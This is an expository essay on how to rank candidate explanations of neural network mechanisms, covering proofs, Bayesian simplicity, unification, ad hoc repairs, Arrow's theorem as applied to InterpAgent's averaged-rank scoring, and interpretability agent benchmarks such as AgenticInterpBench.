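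Across 100 trained networks, the coset explanation never guaranteed an accuracy above 0%. The matrix account didn't yield a useful guarantee either, since it leaves the multiplication step as a black box. The new explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average and took 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. Its guarantee was at least 95% for 45% of the networks and zero for about half. Many of the failures were networks that actually departed from the explanation, for example by lacking neurons for some of the pairs.

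A tight proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero does not refute the coset account. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when translating the informal explanation into a proof. Failing an intervention is strong evidence against an explanation, but passing one is weaker support, because Wu and colleagues got results pointing the same way when they repeated the interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset mechanism.

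The case is also evidence against ranking explanations by brevity. The winning explanation takes the longest to state because it contains both earlier observations and adds more. It is simpler only in that it leaves the least to check.

### How far proofs scale

The main obstacle to scaling proofs up is noise. Gross and colleagues tried approximating three of their network's matrices separately. Each error was small, but the proof didn't account for how the errors combine, so its guarantee had to cover the worst case and became worthless. Such errors can build up further in networks with more layers. But in episode *40* of the AXRP podcast (2025), Gross said that nothing had yet looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling.

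The other bottleneck is that people have had to write a new proof for each network and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to derive one automatically from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but uses one set of features for many layers. The resulting bounds are informative only within a single layer of neurons, not for a full language model, even one with just 33 million parameters.

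Much of the error comes from features that interact at the same neuron, so the project trained crosscoders with a penalty for such interactions. With this penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in the layer tested preserved 63% of the performance recovered by the full set of features, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. Training for explanations that are easier to verify may be more practical than verifying whatever explanation ordinary training produces.

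The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the original proofs, now accepts something weaker than proof. ARC's *AlgZoo* treats an explanation as an estimate of a network's loss, derived from the network's mechanism. To decide whether an explanation is complete, ARC uses "surprise accounting", which, like the two-part code, counts both the explanation and whatever remains surprising given that explanation. Even so, ARC has failed to fully understand one network with just 432 parameters, according to LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast that narrated the post. An agent studying a commercial language model therefore can't expect to rank its candidate explanations by proof, and using a two-part code on a large sample of text is more realistic.

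### Do networks learn simple mechanisms?

Sober argues that no general principle makes simpler hypotheses more probable, and that each successful appeal to simplicity relies on an assumption about the subject being studied. For instance, biologists often prefer the family tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes. This works well if changes are rare, but can pick the wrong tree if some branches change quickly. For neural networks, the corresponding assumption is that training tends to produce simple mechanisms.

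Some evidence supports favouring simpler explanations. The networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied first memorised their training examples, and only much later switched to a general method that also worked on new ones. The training procedure penalised large weights, which probably helped the general method replace memorisation. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) adds theoretical support by describing a Bayesian theory of learning, which predicts that a simpler, less accurate model can sometimes beat a more accurate, complex one.

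But what is simple for a network may not be simple for us. To add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113, a person would add them and subtract 113 if necessary. Networks trained on this task instead turn each number into an angle, add the angles using trigonometric identities and read off the result. Chughtai and colleagues showed that this method is a special case of their matrix account.

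They also expected networks to learn representations with smaller matrices more often, but found only a loose tendency. Two representations with matrices of the same size differed greatly in how often networks learned them. Wu and colleagues later found that ordering all the representations by the size of their smallest set of points matches the order of how often networks learn them. Of the two with same-size matrices, the one learned more often needs at least 25 neurons and the other at least 100. So these networks do seem to learn simpler representations more often, by a measure that nobody had thought of in advance. Because Wu and colleagues already knew the frequencies, a test on other groups would be more convincing.

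Training also produces mechanisms that are more complicated than the task requires. Some of the networks that did not fit Wu and colleagues' explanation had larger weights and worse loss than the others, which suggests that training had reached a poor solution. In GPT-2 small, anyone who preferred the circuit with the fewest heads would consider the backup name movers superfluous.

The number of parts to expect in a circuit may depend on the model's design. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) compared language models on three tasks. The circuits were concentrated in one or two attention heads in models whose heads work in groups that share some of their computations, but spread over tens to hundreds of heads in models whose heads are fully separate, such as GPT-2. A preference for small circuits that works well on the first kind of model could therefore mislead an agent on the second.

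## Scope, unification and explanations patched to fit

An agent can always give a description more scope by making it longer. If a feature activates on French slang and on chess notation, "French slang or chess notation" covers both. But this description doesn't unify them, because seeing the feature activate on slang would give no reason to expect it to activate on chess notation.

A hypothesis unifies two facts when it makes each one evidence about the other. For example, if the hypothesis "this attention head treats all names alike" is true, seeing the head raise or lower the probability of "Mary" suggests that it will do the same for "Priya".

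### How unification adds evidence

This is close to what William Whewell meant by consilience. Someone adjusts a hypothesis to fit one class of facts, then finds that it also fits a different class they had not considered. Myrvold's *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003) uses the example of Newton's law of gravitation. Suppose the Sun's pull varies with an unknown power of distance. The planets' periods grow as the 3/2 power of their distances from the Sun, which requires a power of −2. Their orbits also keep almost the same orientation from one revolution to the next, which requires −2 as well. The two measurements could have disagreed, so their agreement is evidence for a single force.

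In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Kitcher treated explanation itself as unification. In a fuller account from 1989, Kitcher judged a body of explanations by how many conclusions it derives and how few patterns of argument it needs. The patterns must also be stringent, meaning that an argument must meet demanding conditions to count as an instance. Otherwise the single pattern "P, therefore P" would derive everything. Kitcher also ruled out using a pattern selectively, for example by accepting a derivation of Mars's path but rejecting the same derivation for Venus.

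For head 9.9 of GPT-2 small, this standard would favour the explanation that the head copies what it attends to. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built concluded that the head identifies the human recipient of an action. But García-Carrasco and colleagues had reported in 2024 that the same head helps the model complete acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer" and the letters "CE", the head attends to the "O" of "Officer" and copies it. Copying explains both behaviours, while the agent's account needs a second explanation for acronyms. In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid argue that the evidence for a unified theory should include observations beyond its intended domain. Acronym completion is such an observation for a hypothesis about name movers.

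Kitcher didn't settle how to weigh the number of patterns against their stringency and the number of conclusions, so an agent can't use his account to score explanations. *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* also objects that unification can't account for the direction of explanation. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, but we can calculate either from the other. An agent studying a network can at least find the direction by intervening on it.

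### Measuring co-explanation

Wojtowicz and DeDeo's co-explanation, the part of the likelihood that concerns how observations go together, does give a number. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write it as follows, where E is the explanation and the x's are the observations:

co-explanation = log₂ [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

Suppose two heads are each active on half of all texts. If they were unrelated, both would be active on 25% of texts. The hypothesis that they respond to the same signal might raise this to 45%. Each text on which both are active then adds log₂(0.45/0.25), or about 0.85 bits, of support for the hypothesis.

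The hypothesis gives each head only a 5% chance of being active alone, so it loses log₂(0.25/0.05), or about 2.3 bits, on each text where that happens. If its probabilities are right, it still gains 0.53 bits per text on average. After 20 texts, that typically amounts to odds of about 1,600 to one over a hypothesis that treats the heads as unrelated.

Myrvold subtracts the association we already expected. If we knew beforehand that both heads would be active together on 30% of texts, perhaps because both prefer long sentences, the gain on a text where both are active would fall to log₂(0.45/0.30), or 0.58 bits. Myrvold proves that the support two facts give a hypothesis equals the support from each alone plus this unification term. As in Henderson's argument about Copernicus, the extra support comes from Bayes' rule itself.

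Forster replies in *Discussion* that the virtue of unification is better understood as predictive accuracy. The two accounts differ because protection against overfitting matters less with more data, while the advantage in the example grows with every text.

But an agent shouldn't rank candidates by co-explanation alone. A hypothesis that predicts every activation with certainty scores zero, because the joint probability and the separate ones all equal 1. The statement "both heads are active on this text" also scores zero. The ranking should use the full likelihood, which already includes co-explanation if the agent scores the heads' activity jointly. Haklay and colleagues' agent investigated each component separately, so two of its accounts could both fit well without anyone checking whether they predicted how the heads behave together.

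### Broad claims and risk

Like van Fraassen, Karl Popper stressed that adding content to a claim makes it less probable, but he still wanted scientists to prefer bold claims because such claims can be put to more tests.

Bayes' rule can accommodate both points. Suppose an agent tries a sentence about talking instead of giving, and the head copies the name. The first hypothesis below gave this a 95% chance, and the other two gave it 20%. (The numbers are invented.)

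| Hypothesis | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| The head copies names in all sentences | 20% | 54% |
| It copies names only in sentences about giving | 30% | 17% |
| Neither | 50% | 29% |

The broad claim could have failed on more cases, but its probability rose. The modest claim "it copies names in sentences about giving", which covers the first two rows, also rose, from 50% to 71%, and it will always be more probable because the broad claim implies it. An agent that ranked these two by probability would choose the modest claim whatever the evidence. To test the broad claim fairly, the agent has to compare it with a rival that specifies where the behaviour stops.

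### Descriptions that hold only where someone looked

Interpretability researchers have often overestimated the scope of descriptions. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of neurons in the language model BERT. The sentences that most activated one neuron differed by dataset. In Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs; in Wikipedia passages, they described events on particular dates; and in novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases. The neurons in the study averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across four datasets.

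Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, but also in 82% of the lists for random directions in BERT's activations. They saw one in only 14% of the lists of randomly chosen sentences. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this partly to similar sentences having similar activations and each dataset occupying its own region of the activation space. The most extreme sentences in almost any direction are therefore likely to share a topic, so a clear pattern in the top examples from one dataset is weak evidence about what a neuron does on other datasets.

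One remedy is to test on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its prompts from at least two parts of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, but acknowledges that a neuron's strongest activations could still all come from one kind of text. An agent should therefore score a description separately on each kind of text and report those scores with the description.

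Even within one kind of text, a feature may not activate on everything that resembles its examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 examples that activated a feature and asked for ten similar texts. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. DAFI's coverage score is similar, but DAFI writes its texts from a description, so a low score might result from a poor description. The sensitivity test avoids this problem because it doesn't use a description.

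Most features scored well on sensitivity. But of 1,347 features in Gemma 2 2B with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. The generated texts don't seem to have caused these low scores. People compared 62 generated texts that didn't activate the feature with the original examples and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, against 83% for texts that did activate it.

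The figure of about 6% may understate the problem, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in this autoencoder. Average sensitivity was also lower in autoencoders with more features. One known cause of low sensitivity is that a specific feature can activate in place of a general one, so that a "maths" feature does not activate when an "algebra" feature does. The explanation "maths" would then describe all of the feature's examples correctly but also cover algebra text on which the feature does not activate.

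The "previous token" label for a head in Pythia-160M had the same fault. On 150 passages, the head gave the previous token its most attention only 42% of the time. That is still far above chance, which would be about 2% in a 50-token passage, so the head does tend to attend to the previous token, but not consistently enough to justify the label. Limiting the label to the Mary and John task, for which researchers had proposed it, might not make it accurate, since the agent's experiments there didn't consistently show the pattern either.

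Labels for groups of heads can hide more exceptions. In a model that tracks which object is in which box, researchers had described 40 heads as fetching the right object. When Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 on 500 examples, several did not clearly do so. Kitcher's ban on selective use applies here because anyone who explains the group with one pattern has to accept what that pattern implies for each head.

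### Patches

When a description fails on some inputs, the agent can repair it by adding an exception. Popper objected to repairs that make a theory harder to test. Imre Lakatos asked instead whether a repair leads to new predictions and whether any of them come true. Astronomers proposed Neptune to explain irregularities in Uranus's orbit, and this repair passed Lakatos's test because they found the planet close to where they had predicted. They later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit. That proposal was just as testable, but nobody found Vulcan.

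A repaired theory can fit the data perfectly and still be worse off than its rival. Mars takes 1.88 years to go around the sky and appears to reverse direction every 2.14 years. If the Earth and Mars both circle the Sun, the first number determines the second, since 1/(1 − 1/1.88) = 2.14. In a basic Earth-centred system the two are independent, but Ptolemy added a rule tying each planet's motion to the Sun's, which gives the same result. Myrvold points out that the system with the rule can't be more probable than the system without it, because it includes all the same claims plus the rule. If the basic versions of the two theories start out equally probable, Ptolemy's repaired version starts out less probable than the Sun-centred theory, and fitting the data equally well can't make up the difference.

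Deutsch requires explanations to be hard to vary, which guards against the same fault. In the Greek myth of the seasons, the world grows cold each year while the goddess Demeter's daughter is in the underworld. The myth is testable, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and it is false. But its defenders could replace any of the characters without changing what it predicts. The modern explanation depends on the tilt of the Earth's axis, which also implies that the hemispheres have opposite seasons.

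Ayonrinde and Jaburi turn this into a formula. An explanation is hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(E) = log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E

Accuracy here is the probability the explanation assigns to the data. At a local maximum, no small edit to the wording raises the score. If complexity is description length in bits, maximising hv is the same as minimising the total length of a two-part code. The formula therefore mostly restates penalised fit, and it departs from Deutsch's idea in two ways.

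One problem is that the measure counts edits to symbols. Replacing "tilted" with "inclined" barely changes the modern explanation's score, and neither does replacing Demeter with another goddess change the myth's score much. If such near-ties disqualify an explanation, almost no explanation is hard to vary, but if they don't, the myth's interchangeable characters don't count against it.

The formula penalises the myth for detail that someone could delete. But deleting all of it leaves "it gets cold once a year", which is short and accurate, so it could well be a local maximum. Deutsch would not accept that as an explanation of the seasons, because it only restates the fact it should explain.

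They also adapt a measure of ad hocness from Samuel Schindler, P(H) − P(H | E, B), where H is the added assumption, E the original explanation and B the background knowledge. It applies when H helps to explain the awkward data but the rest of the theory counts against H. A difference is a poor choice here because it can never exceed P(H). An assumption whose probability falls from 1% to 0.1% scores 0.009, while one that falls from 50% to 40% scores 0.1, so the far-fetched repair looks less ad hoc than the plausible one. The ratio P(H) / P(H | E, B) would reverse this order, giving 10 for the first and 1.25 for the second.

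### Testing a hypothesis clause by clause

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's scoring guide is more useful than the formula. Its criterion is whether each part of an explanation is needed. An agent can test this by deleting or replacing each clause of its hypothesis in turn and checking whether the predictions get worse. The agent's final report on head 9.9 has many clauses that could be tested this way.

| Clause in the report | Alternative | Test |
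|---|---|---|
| The head is specialised for human names | It copies other things too | Acronyms |
| It favours the first-mentioned person if several could be the recipient | It favours the last-mentioned | Sentences with three people, in different orders |
| It carries structural information, not the name's identity | It carries the name's identity | Patch in its activation from a sentence with other names |
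| It implements a pattern of reciprocal human interaction | It implements a grammatical pattern | None, until someone says how the two would differ |

The agent should delete the last clause because it makes no difference to the predictions as written, even though it sounds like the deepest part of the explanation. The first clause needs at least to be narrowed. The agent found that the head did not respond to companies or planets, but the acronym circuit suggests that it copies capital letters. The third clause is probably wrong. The agent reported that patching did not transfer specific names, whereas Wang and colleagues found that the name movers' output favoured whichever name the heads attended to.

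The agent should run these tests on new texts for which the two versions predict different results, since only those texts can show which version is better. If the original version is right on at least nine of ten such texts, the clause is probably worth keeping, because that result would occur only about 1% of the time if the two versions were equally good.

The agent should also delete clauses one at a time and repeat the tests after each deletion. Two clauses may overlap, as "human names" and "people mentioned earlier" do. Like the backup name movers, each can then look unnecessary because the other is still there, but removing both ruins the description.

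An agent should test an exception on cases other than the failure that prompted it. Suppose the "so far" feature doesn't activate on "to date" in a contract, and the agent adds "except in legal documents" to its description. The longer description fits that case, but it also implies that the feature won't activate on "so far" in contracts. If it does, the agent should remove the exception and count the "to date" case as an error.

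## Turning several criteria into one ranking

An agent that scores candidate explanations for fit, brevity and scope may rank a different one first on each criterion. Kuhn thought that scientists who share the same criteria can reasonably weight them differently, and he concluded that there is no neutral algorithm for choosing between theories.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, distinguishes two meanings of "no algorithm". Kuhn meant that many rules for combining the criteria are acceptable and there is no way to single one out. The phrase could also mean that no acceptable rule exists, which would be worse, because a designer with many acceptable rules can at least pick one and say which. Okasha argues that a theorem about voting seems to lead to the worse conclusion.

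### Arrow's theorem

In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow asked how a society could combine its members' rankings of some options into a single ranking. Okasha treats each criterion as a voter and each theory as an option. Arrow's four conditions then become:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule produces an overall ranking whatever order each criterion puts the candidates in.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion ranks one candidate above another, so does the overall ranking.
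- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two candidates depends only on how each criterion orders those two, and not on where any third candidate comes.
- Non-dictatorship: no single criterion overrides all the others every time it ranks one candidate above another.

Each condition looks harmless, but Arrow proved that no rule can meet all four once there are three or more candidates.

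Majority voting can produce a cycle instead of a ranking. Suppose one metric orders three descriptions A, B, C, another orders them B, C, A, and a third orders them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two of the three metrics, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Averaging the ranks avoids such cycles (here it gives a three-way tie), but it breaks the independence condition. Majority voting meets every condition when there are only two descriptions, but agents usually have more than two.

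*Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau, 2013) gives a short proof of a closely related result. The proof replaces independence with a stronger condition called neutrality. Under neutrality, if every metric ranks one pair of candidates the same way it ranks another pair, the rule must do so too. The proof also assumes that the metrics can rank three candidates in any combination of orders.

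1. Suppose every metric ranks T above S, so the rule does too. Now reverse the metrics one at a time until they all favour S. At some point T stops being ahead. Call the metric responsible d.
2. Take any two candidates, A and C, such that d ranks C above A. The other metrics can order them in any way.
3. Add a candidate B. The metrics before d rank B above both A and C, d ranks it between them, and the metrics after d rank it below both.
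4. Between A and B, the metrics up to and including d favour B. This is how they split just after d was reversed, so B comes out at least level with A.
5. Between B and C, only the metrics before d favour B. This is how they split just before d was reversed, so C comes out ahead of B.
6. C therefore ranks above A. The verdict on A and C can't depend on B, so C ranks above A in every such case, and d is a dictator.

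### Ways around the theorem

Morreau thinks Arrow's own theorem does not apply to science, because its requirement of an unrestricted domain is too strong. This requires the rule to handle every combination of orderings, but many combinations can't arise, because data can change how theories rank on fit but not how they rank on simplicity. In Morreau's toy model of science, which has seven theories and these two criteria, at most 511 of the more than 2.2 billion combinations can arise.

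Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts this criticism but replies that a smaller domain can still have no acceptable rule. The question was only partly settled for the case of one fixed criterion and one that varies. John Weymark had found that all the conditions can be met if neither criterion ever ties two theories. But any three theories will then include at least one pair whose ranking a single criterion always decides.

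Morreau's escape is unlikely to help the designer of an agent. The length of a given description is fixed, just as the simplicity of a theory is. But the designer needs one rule for thousands of features, and that rule should weigh a short, loose description against a long, exact one in the same way each time, a requirement called neutrality. With so many features, the candidates will also turn up in many different orders. Morreau's own proof assumes both neutrality and this variety, and Morreau shows that both can hold even in the toy model.

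The economist Amartya Sen offered a more promising way out. Arrow's rule receives only orderings, which don't show whether one option is slightly or far better than another. Sen showed that acceptable rules exist if the inputs are magnitudes that can be compared from one voter to another. Okasha's main example is Bayes' rule, which multiplies a hypothesis's prior by its likelihood. If A's prior is 20% higher than B's and its likelihood is 10% lower, A's product is 8% higher (1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08), and A ranks above B regardless of which other hypotheses are considered.

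In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, a reply to Okasha's paper of the same main title, Stegenga (2015) doubts that such magnitudes are available for most virtues. Statisticians can measure a model's simplicity by counting its adjustable parameters, but biologists in the 1940s had no parameters to count when they debated whether genes were made of protein or DNA. Stegenga adds that turning several virtues into one prior requires a rule for combining them, and that Arrow's theorem would apply to that rule too.

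Okasha agrees that Sen's method works only in some cases, but denies that the criteria must share a scale. If each criterion has a true zero and no negative values, we can compare a percentage gain on one with a percentage loss on another, which is enough to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

*Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?* objects that Sen's solution would require implausibly fine distinctions between theories. Fine distinctions are easy to get with neural networks, since every metric returns a number with decimals. But we have no reason to think that a gain of 0.2 in a judge's rating is worth as much as a gain of 0.2 in F1. Bits and probabilities do have a common meaning across criteria, so an agent that uses them can adopt Sen's solution.

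Stegenga also raises the problem of "Voter fraud". There is no agreed list of criteria comparable to an election's register of voters, so splitting one criterion into two gives it an extra vote. For example, Ayonrinde and Jaburi list accuracy and co-explanation as separate virtues, although co-explanation is part of the likelihood. A rule that gave each a vote would count some of the fit twice.

### InterpAgent's averaged ranks

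InterpAgent, the system that revises its descriptions of a feature in a loop, is a good test of these worries. It ranks the candidates on each of seven metrics and averages the ranks, a method known as a Borda count. The lowest average wins. As Marin-Llobet and Ferrando define them, the metrics are:

- Detection: the F1 score of a language model that uses the description to pick out activating texts.
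- Fuzzing: how often a language model agrees that one or two highlighted tokens caused the activation.
- Surprisal: how much better the activating texts fit the description than the controls do, as rated by a language model.
- Embedding similarity: the same comparison, using numerical representations of meaning.
- Judge: a language model's rating of how well the description captures the feature's top examples.
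- p-value: how surprising the gap in activation between the two groups of texts would be if the feature did not distinguish them.
- Effect size: that gap in standard deviations, also called Cohen's d.

The last two criteria, the effect size d and the p-value, are nearly the same measurement. The p-value is calculated from a statistic t, which equals d × √(n/2) when both groups contain n texts. A larger effect size therefore almost always means a smaller p-value, so two of the seven votes depend on the activation gap. Detection, surprisal, embedding similarity and the judge's rating also overlap heavily, since they all measure how well the explanation's wording matches a set of texts.

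Fuzzing has a different fault. InterpAgent highlights tokens at random, so a judge who correctly applies a precise description will often have to say that the highlighted tokens did not cause the activation, which lowers the score.

The default ranking does not include an intervention test. Adding one as an eighth metric would not help much, because the other seven could outweigh it even if the description failed the test completely.

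Averaging ranks also favors a candidate that has inferior copies. Suppose A beats B on two of three metrics, and the agent then adds two rewordings of B that are slightly worse than B on every metric. B can now overtake A in average rank, even though neither candidate's scores have changed.

| Candidates | Metric 1 | Metric 2 | Metric 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two candidates* | | | | |
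| A | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.33 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| *Four candidates* | | | | |
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| B, reworded | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| B, reworded again | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.67 |

A wins at first, but B wins once the copies are added, even though there is no new evidence about A or B. On the one metric where A is weaker than B, the copies rank between them, so A is three places behind B instead of one. This problem can affect InterpAgent because its revisions are often close to rewordings of one another.

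Marin-Llobet and Ferrando describe a filter that could prevent the reversal. It is supposed to remove dominated candidates, those for which another candidate is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. If the filter ran first, it would remove both copies of B, and A would win again.

The published figures show that dominated candidates are not removed before the ranking. For the feature that activates on informal French, the winning revision dominates two of the others. If those two had been removed first, the average ranks of the remaining three candidates would add up to 6 (1 + 2 + 3). Instead, the figures include average ranks for all five candidates, which add up to 15. The original label finished last, behind both dominated revisions, although no candidate dominates it.

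Running the filter first would only partly fix the problem. If a rewording is as good as the description it copies, and which one scores higher on each metric is a matter of chance, the filter will remove the rewording only once in 128 times, when it loses on all seven metrics.

### A narrow win and a high win rate

In InterpAgent's other published case, only a small margin separated the first and second of six candidate descriptions of one feature. These are the three that no other candidate dominates.

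| Metric | Code and equations | Medical research | Pharmacology and geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fuzzing | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Surprisal | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| Embedding similarity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Judge | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| p-value | under 0.001 | 0.064 | under 0.001 |
| Effect size | 13.07 | 0.99 | 8.54 |
| Average rank among all six | 2.29 | 2.57 | 3.36 |

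"Code and equations" came first, but compared directly with "medical research", it wins on two metrics, loses on two and ties on three. Its lead therefore depends entirely on where the other four candidates rank. Recalculating the ranks without one dominated revision, which mentions Spanish word forms, leaves the top two tied at 2.14. The result also depends on counting the activation gap twice, as a p-value and as an effect size, because dropping either puts "medical research" first. InterpAgent reported both descriptions, whereas reporting only the winner would have hidden how close the result was.

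Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's main evidence that revision helps is how often revised descriptions win under the same rule. If an original and its four revisions were equally good, a revision would win 80% of the time by chance, and the win rates with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were close to that. The original label won on 10 of Claude's 60 features, compared with 12 expected by chance, and on 62 of Gemini's 300, compared with 60 expected by chance. These differences are far too small to show that revision helped. They are even weaker evidence because InterpAgent aims each revision at the metrics on which earlier candidates did worst.

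The 80% figure assumes that the revisions differ from one another as much as they differ from the original. If they are near-copies, the right figure could be very different:

- If all the metrics agree, the original beats every copy or loses to every copy, and a revision comes first 50% of the time.
- If each metric is equally likely to favour the original or the whole group of copies, and the copies always finish in the same order, the reversal effect takes over. The original then has to win on at least six metrics out of seven, so a revision comes first 94% of the time.

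GPT-4o mini's revisions won for 64% of features, which would be encouraging if the baseline were 50% but a bad sign if it were 80%. To find out which baseline applies, someone could run a control in which a model rewords each original label four times without seeing any new evidence, then put the results through the same ranking.

### Other ways to combine the scores

A designer could replace averaged ranks with pass marks, as DAFI does when it requires a feature's hypotheses to pass all three of its tests. A high score on one test then can't make up for failing another, and adding rivals can't change whether a candidate passes. But the marks have to be set sensibly, and a near miss counts as a complete failure. Suppose the six candidates needed a judge's rating of at least 0.7 and a p-value below 0.05. "Code and equations" would fail the first requirement and "medical research" would narrowly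 fail the second. Only "pharmacology and geometry" would pass, though it came third under InterpAgent's rule. Pass marks also provide no way to choose between several candidates that pass.

Strict priority ranks candidates by the most important criterion and uses the next one only to break ties. Okasha notes that this satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except non-dictatorship, which an empiricist might happily give up by putting fit to the data first. But if a score of 0.801 always beats 0.800, the second criterion will hardly ever matter, and the rule will favour descriptions that fit noise in the sample. Treating close scores as ties creates another problem, since A can tie with B and B with C while A clearly beats C. The winner can also depend on which criterion comes first. Putting effect size first selects "code and equations", while putting the judge's rating first, with effect size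 as the tie-breaker, selects "medical research".

A weighted sum lets a large gain on one metric outweigh a small loss on another, which averaged ranks can't do, but it assumes that someone knows how much each metric should count. The plain average of the five metrics that run from 0 to 1 ranks "medical research" above "code and equations", by 0.95 to 0.88. If effect size is included without rescaling, "code and equations" wins easily because 13.07 outweighs everything else. Designers often rescale each metric so that the best candidate gets 1 and the worst gets 0. But then a new, very bad candidate changes the other candidates' scores, and rankings can reverse again. Akaike's score and the two-part code are safer weighted sums because their weights come from an argument about prediction or coding and don't depend on which candidates are present.

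Boyer-Kassem (2026), in *Theory choice with ordinal grading*, objects that the numbers in a points system are often arbitrary and that a single mistaken score always shifts the total. The alternative is to grade each theory on each criterion, from "poor" to "excellent", and rank the theories by their median grade. A grade doesn't depend on the other candidates, so adding copies of B can't put B ahead of A. *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts* also avoids Arrow's theorem by using a shared set of verdicts instead of rankings.

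But a description can have a high median grade despite a serious failure. One graded "excellent" for detection, "excellent" for brevity and "poor" on an intervention has a median of "excellent", even if only the intervention tested what the description claims. Boyer-Kassem suggests vetoing the result when the top theories have certain combinations of grades. An agent would need such a veto for any test that a true description must pass.

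Calculating one posterior probability for each candidate avoids arbitrary weights, because how much each piece of evidence changes the odds determines how much it counts. But none of InterpAgent's seven metrics is a likelihood, so an agent can't get a posterior by combining them. Each description would have to give a probability that the feature activates on each test text. The agent would also have to allow for similarities between texts. Ten texts that each favour A by two to one multiply the odds on A by 1,024 if they are independent, but only by two if they all repeat the same test.

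Copies also distort rankings by posterior probability, but in the opposite direction. Suppose A and B each have a probability of 50%, and the agent splits B's probability equally among three wordings of it. A is then three times as probable as each wording, although A and B are still equally probable. The agent should therefore merge candidates that make the same predictions before it ranks them.

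Reporting the whole frontier, meaning every candidate that no other dominates, requires the fewest assumptions because it needs no weights, pass marks or order of priority. However, it gets less selective as metrics are added, because a candidate can stay on the frontier by scoring best on one metric. With seven unrelated metrics, no ties and five equally good candidates, each candidate has at most a 3% chance of being dominated. The original label for the French feature never mentions French, and the judge gave it zero, but it stays on the frontier because it had the best surprisal score, 0.77 against 0.75 for the next best.

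A frontier is more useful for planning the next experiment than as a final answer. If it contains the explanations "code and equations" and "medical research", the agent can test the feature on medical prose without symbols and on code unrelated to medicine. If both activate the feature, neither explanation is complete, and combining the old scores differently would not have made either one complete.

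## Checking the criteria against known answers

A criterion can sound sensible and still favour false explanations. To test one, researchers can collect cases in which the right explanation is known, rank the candidates in each case by the criterion, and count how often the right one comes first. Such cases are hard to find for neural networks, so researchers have built networks around mechanisms they chose, relied on published findings about trained networks, and looked inside networks for tests that don't require a known answer. They have done this mostly to grade agents, so the evidence about criteria is often indirect.

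### Networks built around a known mechanism

A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so the programmer knows what each part does. But compiled weights look very different from trained ones. *InterpBench* (2024) makes the networks more realistic by training a second network to respond to interchange interventions as the compiled one does, with a penalty if parts outside the circuit contribute to the output.

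*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) turned 84 of these networks into a benchmark called AgenticInterpBench. It gave each of the circuits' 163 components a short description and one of five role labels, such as "indicator" or "aggregator". For example, in a network that computes what share of the tokens so far are "x", a layer of neurons detects each "x" and an attention head averages the detections.

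Their agent, HyVE, receives the circuit and a few examples of the network's inputs and outputs. It takes one component at a time, observes its activations, proposes a hypothesis and intervenes to test it. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE proposes another, up to a limit of three. Finally, it labels and describes each component and reports what task the network performs.

Two language models score the written answers, and only the lower score counts, because Khan and colleagues think crediting a false claim does more harm than undervaluing an incomplete one. Khan and colleagues compared these scores with human scores on a sample of ten tasks. Agreement was 0.76 for component descriptions and 0.80 for task descriptions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

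| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right role label | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Component description score | 46% | 58% | 59% | 25% |
| Right task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

An agent that labelled every component a "mapper" would be right 44% of the time, because 72 of the 163 components are mappers. The description scores are therefore a better guide to whether HyVE found the mechanism. The best of them is 59%, with half credit for partly correct answers.

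The most useful result for ranking comes from running HyVE without its tests, so that the first hypothesis went straight into the final answer. Task accuracy fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini and from 75% to 65% with Claude, but by only three percentage points with GPT-5.4 and one with Qwen. Because the right answers are known, these drops are evidence that interventions help an agent reach better explanations.

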